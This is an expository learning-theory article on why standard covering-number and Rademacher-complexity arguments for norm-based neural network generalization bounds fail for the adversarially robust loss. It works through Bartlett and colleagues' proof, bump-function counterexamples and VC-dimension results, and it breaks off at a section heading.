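# Why the adversarially robust loss defeats standard covering-number arguments

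## What a cover is and what the robust loss is

A generalization bound is a proven limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. For neural networks, many such bounds depend on the sizes, or norms, of the weight matrices. A common way to prove a norm-based bound is to approximate the infinite class of networks by a finite list of representatives, called a cover, and derive the bound from the length of the list. This works for ordinary losses but fails for the adversarially robust loss, which scores a network on the worst input within a small distance of each example. Two groups encountered the problem in 2018, and later proofs have avoided it, with different drawbacks.

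### Training loss, test loss and the robust loss

A network f takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output. A loss function ℓ compares the output with the correct label y. We can combine the network and loss into one function, h(x,y) = ℓ(f(x),y). Each choice of weights gives one h, and H is the class of all such functions.

The training loss of h is its average loss on the n training examples. The test loss is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

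Now let an adversary replace x by any point of a perturbation set B(x). Usually B(x) holds every x' within distance ε of x in some norm. With the Euclidean norm it is a round ball; with the maximum norm it is a cube, and the adversary may shift every coordinate by up to ε. The robust loss is the largest loss the adversary can cause:

h̃(x,y) = max over x' in B(x) of h(x',y)

If B(x) is closed and bounded and h varies continuously with the input, some point x* in B(x), called the worst-case input, attains the maximum. For example, let f(x) = x in one dimension, with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). At x = 1 with label y = +1, the ordinary loss is 0. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can choose any x' between 0.9 and 1.1. The worst choice is x* = 0.9, which gives a robust loss of 0.1.

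The robust generalization gap is the expected robust loss on new data minus the average robust loss on the training data. It can be large in practice. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an image classifier with about 96% robust accuracy on its training images and 47% on test images.

Either gap needs little theory when h is fixed in advance. The training loss is then an average of n independent numbers, and it converges to its expected value at the rate 1/√n. But training uses the data to choose an h with low training loss, so the theorems bound the gap for every member of H at once, including the chosen one.

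### Covers and covering numbers

The worst gap is easy to bound for a finite class. If H had N members, the chance that at least one has a large gap would be at most N times the chance for a single member. That chance falls exponentially in n, so N enters the bound only through its logarithm, and the worst gap is of order √(ln N / n). A class of networks has infinitely many members, but many are nearly the same function. This suggests keeping a few representatives and letting each stand in for its neighbours.

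This needs a notion of distance. The empirical distance between two functions g and h is the root-mean-square difference of their values on the training points:

‖g − h‖ = √( (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ,yᵢ) − h(xᵢ,yᵢ))² )

This distance depends only on the n training points. Two functions that agree on all of them are at distance zero, however much they differ elsewhere, so it is a pseudometric rather than a metric.

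A cover of H at resolution ζ is a finite set of functions such that every h in H lies within distance ζ of at least one of them. The covering number N(H, ζ) is the size of the smallest such set. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) describes it as the number of "representative predictors" needed to approximate the whole class on the sample. The logarithm of N(H, ζ), called the metric entropy, appears in the bounds.

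Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that fits on one line. Take the functions wx, where w is a single number with |w| ≤ M and the inputs satisfy |x| ≤ B. (B alone is a bound on the size of the inputs; B(x) is the perturbation set.) Two such functions differ at x by

|wx − w'x| = |w − w'|·|x| ≤ |w − w'|·B

so they lie within ζ of each other as soon as the two weights lie within ζ/B. A cover of the interval from −M to M is therefore also a cover of the functions. Each grid point takes care of a stretch of length 2ζ/B around it, the interval has length 2M, and MB/ζ grid points are enough. For M = 2, B = 3 and ζ = 0.1 the stretches have length 1/15, the interval has length 4, and the count is 60. (The points have to sit at the midpoints of the stretches. A grid that starts at the end of the interval, as the printed one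 does, needs 61.)

Halving ζ doubles this count. With more weights, the count grows much faster as ζ shrinks. The standard estimate of the covering number for a ball of radius r in k dimensions is (3r/ζ)^k, whose logarithm is k·ln(3r/ζ). The log-size of a cover built from a grid over the weights therefore grows linearly with the number of weights in the network. Much of the work in deriving norm-based bounds goes into avoiding this linear growth, chiefly through Maurey's lemma, which gives covers whose log-size grows only with the logarithm of the dimension.

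The example also contains a step that is easy to overlook. It compares wx and w'x at the same x.

### From covers to the generalization gap

Between the covering number and the gap stands one more quantity, the Rademacher complexity. Toss a fair coin for each training example and write σᵢ = +1 or −1 for the result. Then look for the member of the class whose values line up best with the tosses, and average over all the tosses:

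R(H) = E[ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ,yᵢ) ]

The signs are random, so R(H) measures how well the class can fit noise. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because that function's correlation with the signs averages to zero. If instead the losses in the class can take every pattern of zeros and ones on the training points, then some h equals 1 exactly where the sign is +1, and the complexity is 1/2.

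For losses with values in [0, C], the theorem that connects this to the gap reads as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every h in H satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2R(H) + 3C·√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The random signs come from a technique called symmetrization, which replaces the expected loss with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping their i-th examples flips the sign of the i-th difference in loss without changing the expected worst gap. Splitting the result into one term for each sample gives the factor 2. This bounds the worst gap in expectation. Changing one training example moves the worst gap by at most C/n, so McDiarmid's concentration inequality gives a bound that holds with high probability, at the expense of adding the last term. That term has a factor of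 3 because the proof uses the inequality twice, the second time to replace the complexity averaged over all possible training sets with the complexity on the one at hand.

The last term does not depend on the class, and it is small, about 0.022 when C = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01. The bound therefore depends on the class only through 2R(H). For the class that fits every pattern of zeros and ones, 2R(H) = 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most a little over 1. This is trivial, because both losses lie between 0 and 1.

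One might worry that the detour through random signs loses something. Yin and colleagues point out that it loses little, because the Rademacher complexity also bounds the worst gap in the class from below, up to constants. (The worst gap in the class, that is. The network that training actually finds may do a good deal better.)

The remaining step is to bound R(H) by covering numbers. The direct way is to take one cover at resolution ζ and replace each h by its nearest representative. For losses in [0, 1], this replacement adds at most ζ to the bound, and the finite set of representatives has complexity at most √(2 ln N(H, ζ) / n) by Massart's lemma. A finer cover makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so we have to choose ζ to balance the two.

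Dudley's integral does better by using all resolutions together. For a class of losses in [0, 1] that contains the zero function, and for any α > 0,

R(H) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(H, ζ)) dζ, with ζ running from α to 1

The constants in the bound vary slightly between sources. The proof uses chaining, which *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) describes as the basic trick behind bounds of this kind. We take covers at resolutions 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The first needs only the zero function, since every loss in [0, 1] is within distance 1 of it. For a given h, we pick the nearest representative in each cover and write h as a sum of steps from zero to the representative at resolution 1/2, then to the one at 1/4, and so on down to α, plus a small remainder.

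The step that arrives at resolution ζ starts at a point within 2ζ of h and ends at a point within ζ of h, so its length is at most 3ζ. There are at most N(H, ζ)² such steps, one for each pair of representatives. By Massart's lemma, these steps contribute at most 6ζ·√(ln N(H, ζ) / n). The 12 in the bound comes from writing this as 12/√n times the area of a rectangle with width ζ/2 and height √(ln N(H, ζ)). The rectangles for the halving resolutions fit side by side under the curve √(ln N), so their total area is at most the integral.

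So the long steps run between the few members of the coarse covers, and the many members of the fine covers matter only for tiny steps. A fine cover may therefore be very large without loosening the bound much.

How much this helps depends on how fast the covers grow. Suppose ln N(H, ζ) = K²/ζ² for some constant K, the growth that Maurey's lemma produces. A single cover then gives a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/4). Dudley's integral gives 12K·ln(1/α)/√n plus 4α, which with α = 1/√n shrinks like 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor. This improves the rate but not the constants. For K = 1, the single cover gives the smaller bound until n is well over a million, so these bounds are more useful for how they scale than for their numerical values.

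Both theorems are old and well established. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of each that a computer can check.

### Four ways to measure a matrix

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Norm-based bounds differ in which norm they use to measure W, and four norms are common. We will use the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5) as an example.

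| Norm | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | The largest factor by which W lengthens any vector | √45 ≈ 6.71 |
| Frobenius | The square root of the sum of the squared entries | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| (2,1)-norm | The sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Entrywise 1-norm | The sum of the absolute values of the entries | 3 + 4 + 0 + 5 = 12 |

The vector (1, 3) attains the spectral norm because W sends it to (15, 15), which is √45 times as long. The value of the (2,1)-norm depends on whether the sum runs over rows or columns. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) define it by columns but apply it to the transposed weight matrix, which gives the sum over rows in the table. Each row holds the weights that lead into one unit of the layer.

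For every matrix, the norms follow the order in the table, with the spectral norm smallest, then the Frobenius norm, the (2,1) norm and the entrywise 1-norm. The differences can be large when the layer is wide. For the identity matrix with m rows, the spectral norm is 1, the Frobenius norm is √m, and the other two are both m. Two bounds may therefore both appear independent of the width m even though one depends on it through the norm.

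### What carries over to the robust loss

Write H̃ for the class of robust losses h̃, one for each h in H. Neither theorem above asks where the functions in the class come from. The first needs values in [0, C], and the maximum of numbers in [0, C] is again in [0, C]. So it applies to H̃ as it stands:

robust test loss ≤ robust training loss + 2R(H̃) + 3C·√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here R(H̃) is the robust Rademacher complexity, which the literature calls adversarial Rademacher complexity. Dudley's integral also applies, with N(H̃, ζ) in place of N(H, ζ), if H̃ contains the zero function, as Xiao and colleagues assume.

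The standard argument for deep networks has three steps. The first two produce an estimate of the covering number, and the third uses that estimate in Dudley's integral. According to *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), only the third step applies directly to the robust loss, so the whole difficulty in this approach is to bound the covering number N(H̃, ζ).

The question dates to 2018, when two groups independently extended Rademacher complexity to the robust loss. In *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, Khim and Loh (2018) bounded the complexity for linear classifiers, used a substitute loss for neural networks, and named a covering-number analysis as "an avenue for future work". Yin and colleagues also bounded the complexity for linear classifiers, and used a substitute loss for networks with one hidden layer. They described the generalization problem for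 deep networks as "still wide open".

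## The standard covering argument for a deep network, step by step

Researchers would like to extend Bartlett and colleagues' proof for the ordinary loss to the robust loss. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues call the proof's result the tightest norm-based bound for standard training. Much of the proof depends on the training inputs staying fixed, which they do because there is no adversary.

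A network with L layers computes

f(x) = φ_L(W_L φ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} ⋯ φ₁(W₁x) ⋯ ))

Each activation φᵢ is a fixed nonlinear function with φᵢ(0) = 0. Its Lipschitz constant ρᵢ is the largest factor by which φᵢ can stretch the distance between two inputs. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has ρᵢ = 1. The weight matrix Wᵢ has spectral norm at most sᵢ and entrywise 1-norm at most aᵢ.

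The n training inputs form the columns of a matrix X. The product W₁X contains the first layer's response to every input, and the whole network maps X to a matrix of n outputs. The proof covers these output matrices. Here ‖·‖ denotes the Frobenius norm for data matrices such as X and W₁X, and the spectral norm for weight matrices. The Frobenius distance between two output matrices is √n times their empirical distance.

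### Step 1: matrix covering

The building block is a cover of the products WX, where X is one fixed matrix and W ranges over all m × d matrices with entrywise 1-norm at most a. It comes from Maurey's lemma, which is about mixtures. Suppose that a point U is a weighted sum of some corner points, that the weights are nonnegative and add up to a, and that every corner point has norm at most b. Then for any whole number k we can pick k corner points, with repeats allowed, such that

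‖U − (a/k)·(sum of the k corner points)‖² ≤ a²b²/k

The error does not depend on how many corner points there were to pick from.

The proof picks them at random. Draw one corner point, with probability equal to its weight divided by a, and multiply it by a. The expected value of the result is exactly U. A single draw may land far from U, but its expected squared distance from U is at most its expected squared norm, which is at most a²b². Now average k independent draws. Their errors have mean zero and are independent, so the cross terms vanish in expectation and the expected squared error falls to a²b²/k. Some outcome must do at least as well as the average, so a good choice of k corner points exists. (The argument does not find it. For counting, existence is enough.)

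To use this for WX, let xⱼ be the j-th row of X, which holds the values of input coordinate j across all n examples. Row i of WX is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over j. So WX is a weighted sum of matrices that each have xⱼ or −xⱼ in row i and zeros everywhere else. These 2dm matrices are the corner points. Their weights are the absolute values |Wᵢⱼ|, which add up to at most a. If they add up to less than a, we can split the shortfall equally between a corner point and its negative, which cancel. Each corner point has the same norm as some row of X, so its norm is at most b whenever ‖X‖ ≤ b.

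With k = ⌈a²b²/ζ²⌉ draws the error is at most ζ. There are (2dm)^k ways to pick k corner points in order, so the products WX have a cover with

ln N ≤ ⌈a²b²/ζ²⌉ · ln(2dm)

The number of weights, dm, appears only inside the logarithm. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, at a resolution where ab/ζ = 10, the log-size is 100 × 14.5, or about 1,450. A volume-based grid over the million weights, fine enough to guarantee the same accuracy, has log-size 1,000,000 × ln 30, or about 3.4 million. Older covering proofs took the second approach. Bartlett and colleagues point to a proof in a 1999 textbook by Anthony and Bartlett that covers all the weights explicitly, so the number of weights appears as a factor.

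Maurey's lemma gives a smaller cover than the grid only at coarse resolutions. As ζ shrinks, the log-size of the cover from Maurey's lemma grows like 1/ζ², while that of the grid grows like ln(1/ζ). At ab/ζ = 1,000, the log-size is 8 million for the grid and 14.5 million for Maurey's lemma. But Dudley's integral depends mostly on the coarse resolutions, so Maurey's lemma is usually the better choice.

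Each member of the cover has the form W'X, where X is fixed and W' has at most k nonzero entries. The list of these sparse matrices W' is the same for every X, but which one stands in for a given W depends on X. Consider a single output unit with weights (½, ½), and let a = 1 and k = 1, so that the list consists of (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives. If the only training input is (1, 1), the unit outputs 1, and (1, 0) matches it exactly. If the only training input is (1, −3), the unit outputs −1, and the exact match is (−1, 0). This is a poor approximation of the weights, and its output at (1, 1) is wrong by 2. The cover allows this error because it guarantees accuracy only on the training set, which in this case does not include (1, 1).

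A cover can work for all inputs at once if it approximates the weight matrix W itself. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin* (2019) constructs such a cover for m × m matrices with Frobenius norm at most r. Every W has a representative W' in the cover within spectral distance ζ, so ‖Wx − W'x‖ ≤ ζ‖x‖ for every x. The cover's log-size is at most 36·m·r²·ln(9m)/ζ², where the width m also appears as a factor outside the logarithm.

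### Step 2: induction over the layers

Matrix covering applies directly to the first layer because its input X is fixed. The second layer's input, φ₁(W₁X), varies with W₁, so Bartlett and colleagues first replace W₁X with one of finitely many matrices.

Take a cover of the products W₁X at resolution ζ₁, with N₁ members. Each member F is one particular matrix, and so is φ₁(F). Matrix covering therefore applies again, now to the products W₂φ₁(F), and gives a cover at resolution ζ₂ with at most N₂ members. Do this separately for each F and pool the results, which gives at most N₁N₂ matrices. Continue in the same way up to layer L, and apply the last activation. The sizes multiply, so the log-sizes add:

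ln N ≤ ln N₁ + ln N₂ + ⋯ + ln N_L

Each Nᵢ has to be large enough for any input matrix that the earlier layers can produce. Layer j stretches its input by at most ρⱼsⱼ, so such a matrix has norm at most ‖X‖·ρ₁s₁⋯ρᵢ₋₁sᵢ₋₁. This bound requires the members of the cover to come from weights that obey the spectral limits. Maurey's sparse matrices obey the limit on the entrywise 1-norm but may exceed the spectral limit. Replacing each product they form with a nearby one formed from permitted weights fixes this and at most doubles the resolution, which affects only the constants.

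The construction is a tree. The root is X, its branches lead to the members of the first cover, and each member branches to its own cover for the next layer. If the root has 10 branches, each first-level node has 20 and each second-level node has 30, the tree has 6,000 leaves. To find the representative of a particular network, we start at the root and move to the member of the first cover closest to W₁X. From that matrix, F, we follow the branch to the matrix closest to W₂φ₁(F), and so on down. Choices at lower levels don't change the matrices higher up. Two members of the first cover can have different branches below them, since each set is fitted to its own input matrix.

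It remains to check that the leaf at the end of this walk is close to the network's true output. Let Xᵢ be the true input to layer i and X̂ᵢ the input on the chosen path, and let Δᵢ = ‖Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ‖. The path continues to a matrix F̂ᵢ within ζᵢ of WᵢX̂ᵢ. By the triangle inequality,

‖WᵢXᵢ − F̂ᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ(Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)‖ + ‖WᵢX̂ᵢ − F̂ᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖Δᵢ + ζᵢ

The activation stretches this by at most ρᵢ, which gives the error recursion:

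Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ ρᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖Δᵢ + ζᵢ)

The term ‖Wᵢ‖Δᵢ is the error from earlier layers, passed through the true weights. The term ζᵢ is the new error from replacing the true weights with their representative, when both are applied to the same matrix X̂ᵢ. The recursion starts from Δ₁ = 0 because the true network and its representative both receive X.

For example, let a network have three ReLU layers, each with spectral norm 2, and cover each layer at resolution 0.1. The errors after the three layers are at most 0.1, then 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, then 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. In general, the error that arises at layer j grows by a factor of at most ρs at every later layer:

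Δ_{L+1} ≤ Σⱼ ζⱼρⱼ · (product of ρₗsₗ over the layers l after j)

The resolutions ζᵢ are still free. A mistake in an early layer passes through more matrices, so early layers need finer covers in a network that amplifies its inputs. Bartlett and colleagues give each layer a share αᵢ of the total permitted error ζ, with the shares adding up to 1, and set

ζᵢ = αᵢζ / (ρᵢ · product of ρₗsₗ over the layers l after i)

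The final error is then at most ζ. To add up the log-sizes, suppose for simplicity that the input dimension d is no larger than the width m, so that every logarithm is at most ln(2m²). Ignoring the rounding up, the sum comes to

ln N ≤ (‖X‖² ln(2m²)/ζ²) · (Π ρᵢsᵢ)² · Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)²/αᵢ²

The last factor is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to (aᵢ/sᵢ)^{2/3}. Its value is then (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^{2/3})³, which is the source of the unusual exponent in the final bound. For two layers with ratios aᵢ/sᵢ of 1 and 8, the best shares are 1/5 and 4/5, and the factor is 125. Equal shares would give 260.

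### Step 3: Dudley's integral and the bound

Bartlett and colleagues turn this cover of the network's outputs into a cover for a loss using the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. Their ramp loss is 1 if the margin is negative, 0 if it is at least some chosen γ, and falls linearly in between. A change in the outputs changes this loss by at most 2/γ times as much, so outputs within ζγ/2 of each other on the training inputs have losses within ζ.

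The log-size of the cover is of the form K²/ζ², the growth for which Dudley's integral gives a rate of 1/√n up to logarithms. Taking the square root turns the cube in the covering estimate into the power 3/2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( (‖X‖/(γn)) · Π ρᵢsᵢ · (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^{2/3})^{3/2} + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the width. If every training input has norm at most B, then ‖X‖ ≤ B√n, and the whole second part shrinks like 1/√n. The derivation fixes γ and the norm limits in advance. A union bound over a grid of possible values then extends the result to every γ and every network, at the price of some more logarithms.

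If we double the weights of one layer of a ReLU network and halve those of another, the network still computes the same function. The bound also stays the same, because neither the product of the spectral norms nor any ratio aᵢ/sᵢ changes. The number of classes does not appear in the bound. Bartlett and colleagues credit this to working with covers directly, since earlier proofs handled the outputs one class at a time and had a factor of the square root of the number of classes.

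They also describe the bound as independent of the number of layers L outside logarithmic terms. L does not appear explicitly there, but the factor (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^{2/3})^{3/2} still grows with it. The entrywise 1-norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, so each ratio aᵢ/sᵢ is at least 1 and the factor is at least L^{3/2}.

This is less severe for networks whose layers are close to reference matrices Mᵢ chosen beforehand, such as the identity in a residual network, because in the full theorem aᵢ limits the norm of Wᵢ − Mᵢ. The cover needs no extra elements, since WX = (W − M)X + MX and, as long as X is fixed, MX is a constant matrix that only shifts the whole cover.

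Bartlett and colleagues show that the product of spectral norms in the bound is necessary, at least for this class of networks. Any linear function v·x equals ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x), so a deep ReLU network can compute it by passing those two numbers unchanged through its middle layers. The product of the spectral norms in such a network is 2‖v‖. The class of networks with product at most r therefore contains every linear function with ‖v‖ ≤ r/2, so the Rademacher complexity of the class is at least of order r‖X‖/n. This lower bound does not contain the factor with the power 3/2, and the paper leaves open whether that factor is necessary.

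### The two versions of the paper

The proof above follows the first version of the paper, from June 2017, which uses the entrywise 1-norm. A later version replaces that norm with the smaller (2,1)-norm but otherwise keeps the same bound. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 1/1,000, the spectral norm is 1, the (2,1)-norm is about 32 and the entrywise 1-norm is 1,000.

The improvement comes from choosing better corner points. Let rⱼ be the length of xⱼ, the j-th row of X. The first version uses ±xⱼ unscaled, so coordinates with larger values give longer corner points, and the lemma's bound depends on the longest one. The later version divides each row by its length, so every corner point has norm 1 and the weight on it becomes |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights from row i of W add up to at most the length of that row times √(Σ rⱼ²), which equals ‖X‖. Summing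 over the rows gives a total weight of at most the (2,1)-norm of W times ‖X‖. Maurey's lemma then yields the same log-size as before, with a now denoting a bound on the (2,1)-norm.

This gain also makes the list of sparse matrices depend on X, because when we write the members of the new cover as W'X, the nonzero entries of W' contain the factor 1/rⱼ. In the first version, only the choice from the list depended on X. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues return to the entrywise 1-norm in *Bridging the Gap*, where the inputs are adversarial. They consider the difference minor because the two norms are close. That seems to understate the difference for dense layers, where the entrywise 1-norm can exceed the (2,1)-norm by a factor of √d, as in the example with equal entries.

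Limiting only the Frobenius norm would be even more convenient, but this introduces a factor of m in the log-size even when X is fixed. The factor appears in a row-by-row bound because the log-size contains the square of the (2,1)-norm, which can be √m times the Frobenius norm for a matrix with m rows.

Either version can be far smaller than the product of Frobenius norms that layer peeling, the main alternative to covering, typically produces. Suppose a network has ten layers, each 1,000 units wide, and each weight matrix has 100 singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Every Frobenius norm is then 10, and their product is 10 billion. The product of the spectral norms is 1, and the remaining factor is at most about 316,000 with the entrywise 1-norm and 10,000 with the (2,1)-norm.

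### What the proof assumes about the inputs

None of this would work if the inputs changed with the weights. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues speak of an implicit "fixed-sample structure", which they find in layer peeling as well as in covering. In the covering proof it amounts to these premises:

- **The training points alone determine distance.** The cover may therefore pick a representative that behaves quite differently at any other input, as (−1, 0) did at (1, 1).
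- **A network and its representative receive the same inputs.** This is why the error recursion can start from Δ₁ = 0, with no error before the first layer.
- **The inputs to a layer are settled before the proof chooses a cover for that layer.** Maurey's lemma needs a definite matrix from which to form corner points, and the tree provides one at every branching because the weights of later layers have no influence on it.

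## A cover on the training points does not control the maximum over perturbations

The covering proof compares networks only at the n training points, which is enough for the ordinary training loss because it depends only on the networks' values there. The robust training loss depends on their values throughout n perturbation sets, and the empirical distance does not bound how much two networks differ at the other points in those sets.

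### Two networks that agree at a training point

Take a single training input x = 0 with label 0, let ε = 0.1, and let the loss be |f(x) − y|. Compare the zero function with

g(t) = 20·[ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 0.05) + ReLU(t − 0.1)]

The function g is a triangular bump. It is 0 up to t = 0, climbs to 1 at t = 0.05, falls back to 0 at t = 0.1 and stays there. A network with three hidden units computes it. (If the network has no bias terms, a second input coordinate fixed at 1 can supply the shifts.)

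Both functions output 0 at x, so the empirical distance between their losses is 0, and either can represent the other in a cover at any resolution. But the adversary can move the input to 0.05, where g outputs 1, so the robust loss is 1 for g and 0 for the zero function. We derived this example and the larger ones built from it below ourselves; they are not published results.

Trained networks can differ in the same way. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG-19 on the CIFAR-10 images, once in the standard way and once on adversarial examples. Both versions had 0% training error on the unperturbed images. Under a gradient-based attack, the training error was 100% for the standard version and 0.02% for the adversarially trained one. If we score each image 0 when the network is right and 1 when it is wrong, the empirical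 distance between the two networks' scores is 0 on the unperturbed images, but the distance between their robust scores is almost 1.

In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) explain that covers in the empirical distance do not control the robust loss because they require closeness only at the training points, while the robust loss takes a maximum over perturbations of those points. Their own covers require closeness at every input, which would be enough to control the robust loss, but closeness on the perturbation sets would also be enough.

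### A bump beside every training point

The same trick works for a whole class of functions. Put the training inputs at 1, 2, …, n, all with label 0, and keep ε = 0.1. For every pattern b of n zeros and ones, define

f_b(t) = Σ bᵢ·g(t − i)

This function has a bump just to the right of input i if bᵢ = 1, and no bump there if bᵢ = 0. The class H has 2^n members, and all of them are 0 at every training input. On the sample, therefore, the covering number of H is 1 at every resolution and its Rademacher complexity is 0.

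The bump beside input i lies inside that input's perturbation set and outside all the others. The robust loss of f_b at input i is therefore bᵢ. The robust losses take all 2^n patterns on the sample, so the robust Rademacher complexity is 1/2.

The covering number of H̃ is also large. At resolution 1/4, any two patterns that share a representative are within distance 1/2 of each other, so they differ in at most a quarter of the n places. One representative can therefore cover at most about 2^(0.811n) patterns, and a full cover needs at least 2^(0.188n) representatives. For n = 1,000 that is 2^188, while the ordinary loss needs only one.

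This class also has a large robust generalization gap, which large complexity alone does not guarantee. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs instead of n, with an optional bump beside each, and n of them are drawn for training. The function with bumps beside exactly the inputs missing from the training set has zero ordinary loss on every input and zero robust training loss. Its robust test loss is the share of inputs missing from the training set, which is at least 1 − n/N. With N = 10n, the robust generalization gap is at least 0.9.

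This example shows that a small cover of H does not imply a small cover of H̃. It doesn't refute norm-based bounds for the robust loss, because such a bound would also be large for this class. Each bump has output weights 20, −40 and 20, so the Frobenius norm of the output layer reaches about 49√n when all n bumps are present.

### A class that looks simple on every sample

One could object that the bump class looks simple only because the training inputs are away from the peaks of the bumps. If we moved the sample to the peaks, the ordinary losses would also take every pattern. So perhaps a class that is simple on all samples has a simple robust loss.

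Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, show that the VC dimension of a class does not bound the VC dimension of its robust loss class. For classifiers that output +1 or −1, the VC dimension is the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. For any number m, they construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 whose robust loss class has VC dimension at least m, using ordinary balls as the perturbation sets.

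The construction starts with m points x₁, …, x_m whose perturbation sets do not overlap, and defines one classifier h_b for each string b of m zeros and ones. For every i with bᵢ = 1, we pick a point in the perturbation set of xᵢ that no other classifier uses, and let h_b output −1 there. Everywhere else h_b outputs +1. With m = 3 this gives eight classifiers and twelve such points, four in each perturbation set.

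To see that the VC dimension is at most 1, take any two points and look for all four labelings:

- If one of them is not a special point, every classifier labels it +1.
- If both are special points of the same classifier, they always have the same label.
- If they belong to different classifiers, no classifier labels both of them −1.

At least one labeling is missing in each case. If every xᵢ has the label +1, the adversary can make h_b fail at xᵢ exactly when bᵢ = 1, so the robust losses take all 2^m patterns.

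By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension 1 can produce at most n + 1 labelings of any n points. Massart's lemma then bounds its ordinary Rademacher complexity by √(2 ln(n+1)/n), which is about 0.021 for n = 50,000. The robust complexity on a sample of that size can still be 1/2 if m is at least 50,000. So no formula that takes only the ordinary complexity as input can bound the robust complexity of every class.

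The consequences extend beyond Rademacher complexity to learnability itself. In the bump class, a learner could return the zero function, so Montasser and colleagues modify their construction to rule out such an easy solution. For every sample size m, they give a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learning rule, meaning every rule that returns a member of the class, fails for some distribution. Some member of the class has robust error 0 on that distribution, but after m examples the rule returns a classifier with robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining these classes for all m gives a single class that no proper rule can learn robustly, however many examples it gets.

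A covering bound holds for all members of a class at once. If it shrank to zero for the robust loss, it would justify returning any member with the lowest robust training loss, which is a proper rule. So no such bound exists for these classes, whatever method of proof we try. Robust learning is still possible with an improper rule, which may return a classifier from outside the class. The same paper proves that some improper rule succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, although the number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in that dimension.

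It is less clear how much this matters for neural networks, because the classifiers are very artificial. Each perturbation set has to contain 2^(m−1) special points, one for each of the half of the classifiers that have a special point there. Suppose we replace the points with narrow bumps of height 1, so that a continuous function on the line can produce them. Then at least one bump must have a slope of 2^(m−1)/ε or more, which is 10,240 for m = 11 and ε = 0.1. More dimensions leave more room, but bounds on the weights still limit how many bumps fit.

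There are also positive results for more ordinary classes. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers the margin region of a classifier, the set of inputs whose label the adversary can change. If the class of these regions and the original class both have finite VC dimension, a proper rule can learn robustly. The paper states the belief, without proof, that this holds for most natural classes and perturbations. In the construction above, the margin regions are complex because they can contain any subset of x₁, …, x_m. Linear classifiers don't have this problem. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) cites a result by Cullina and colleagues that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of this class.

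### Why the contraction lemma does not help

There is a standard tool for getting from the complexity of a class of networks to the complexity of its losses without covers. Talagrand's contraction lemma concerns functions φ₁, …, φₙ of one number, each with Lipschitz constant at most K. If F is the class of networks, the lemma gives

complexity of the values φᵢ(f(xᵢ)) ≤ K · complexity of the values f(xᵢ)

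where f ranges over F on both sides. For the ordinary loss we set φᵢ(t) = ℓ(t, yᵢ). For example, if outputs and labels lie between −1 and 1, the squared loss (t − yᵢ)² has slope at most 4, so the losses have at most four times the complexity of the networks.

The lemma requires the i-th loss to depend on f only through the number f(xᵢ), and the robust loss does not meet this condition. Every member of the bump class has f(xᵢ) = 0, but the robust loss at xᵢ is 0 for some members and 1 for others, so it is not a function of f(xᵢ) alone. If the lemma did apply, it would bound the robust complexity by K · 0 = 0, but the true value is 1/2.

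We can still use the lemma for part of the work. In binary classification, many losses have the form φ(y·f(x)), where φ is a decreasing function. The adversary does the most damage by making y·f(x') as small as possible, so

max over x' in B(x) of φ(y·f(x')) = φ( min over x' in B(x) of y·f(x') )

Khim and Loh use this identity to move the maximum inside the loss. The right-hand side applies φ to a single number, so contraction can remove φ. This leaves the class of functions that send (x, y) to the minimum of y·f over B(x), and its complexity is as hard to bound as before. In the bump class with the labels changed to −1, each minimum is −bᵢ, and these minima again have complexity 1/2.

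(If B(x) contains only finitely many points, the robust loss depends on finitely many values of f, which makes the problem easier. A ball contains infinitely many.)

### A Lipschitz limit leaves a constant error

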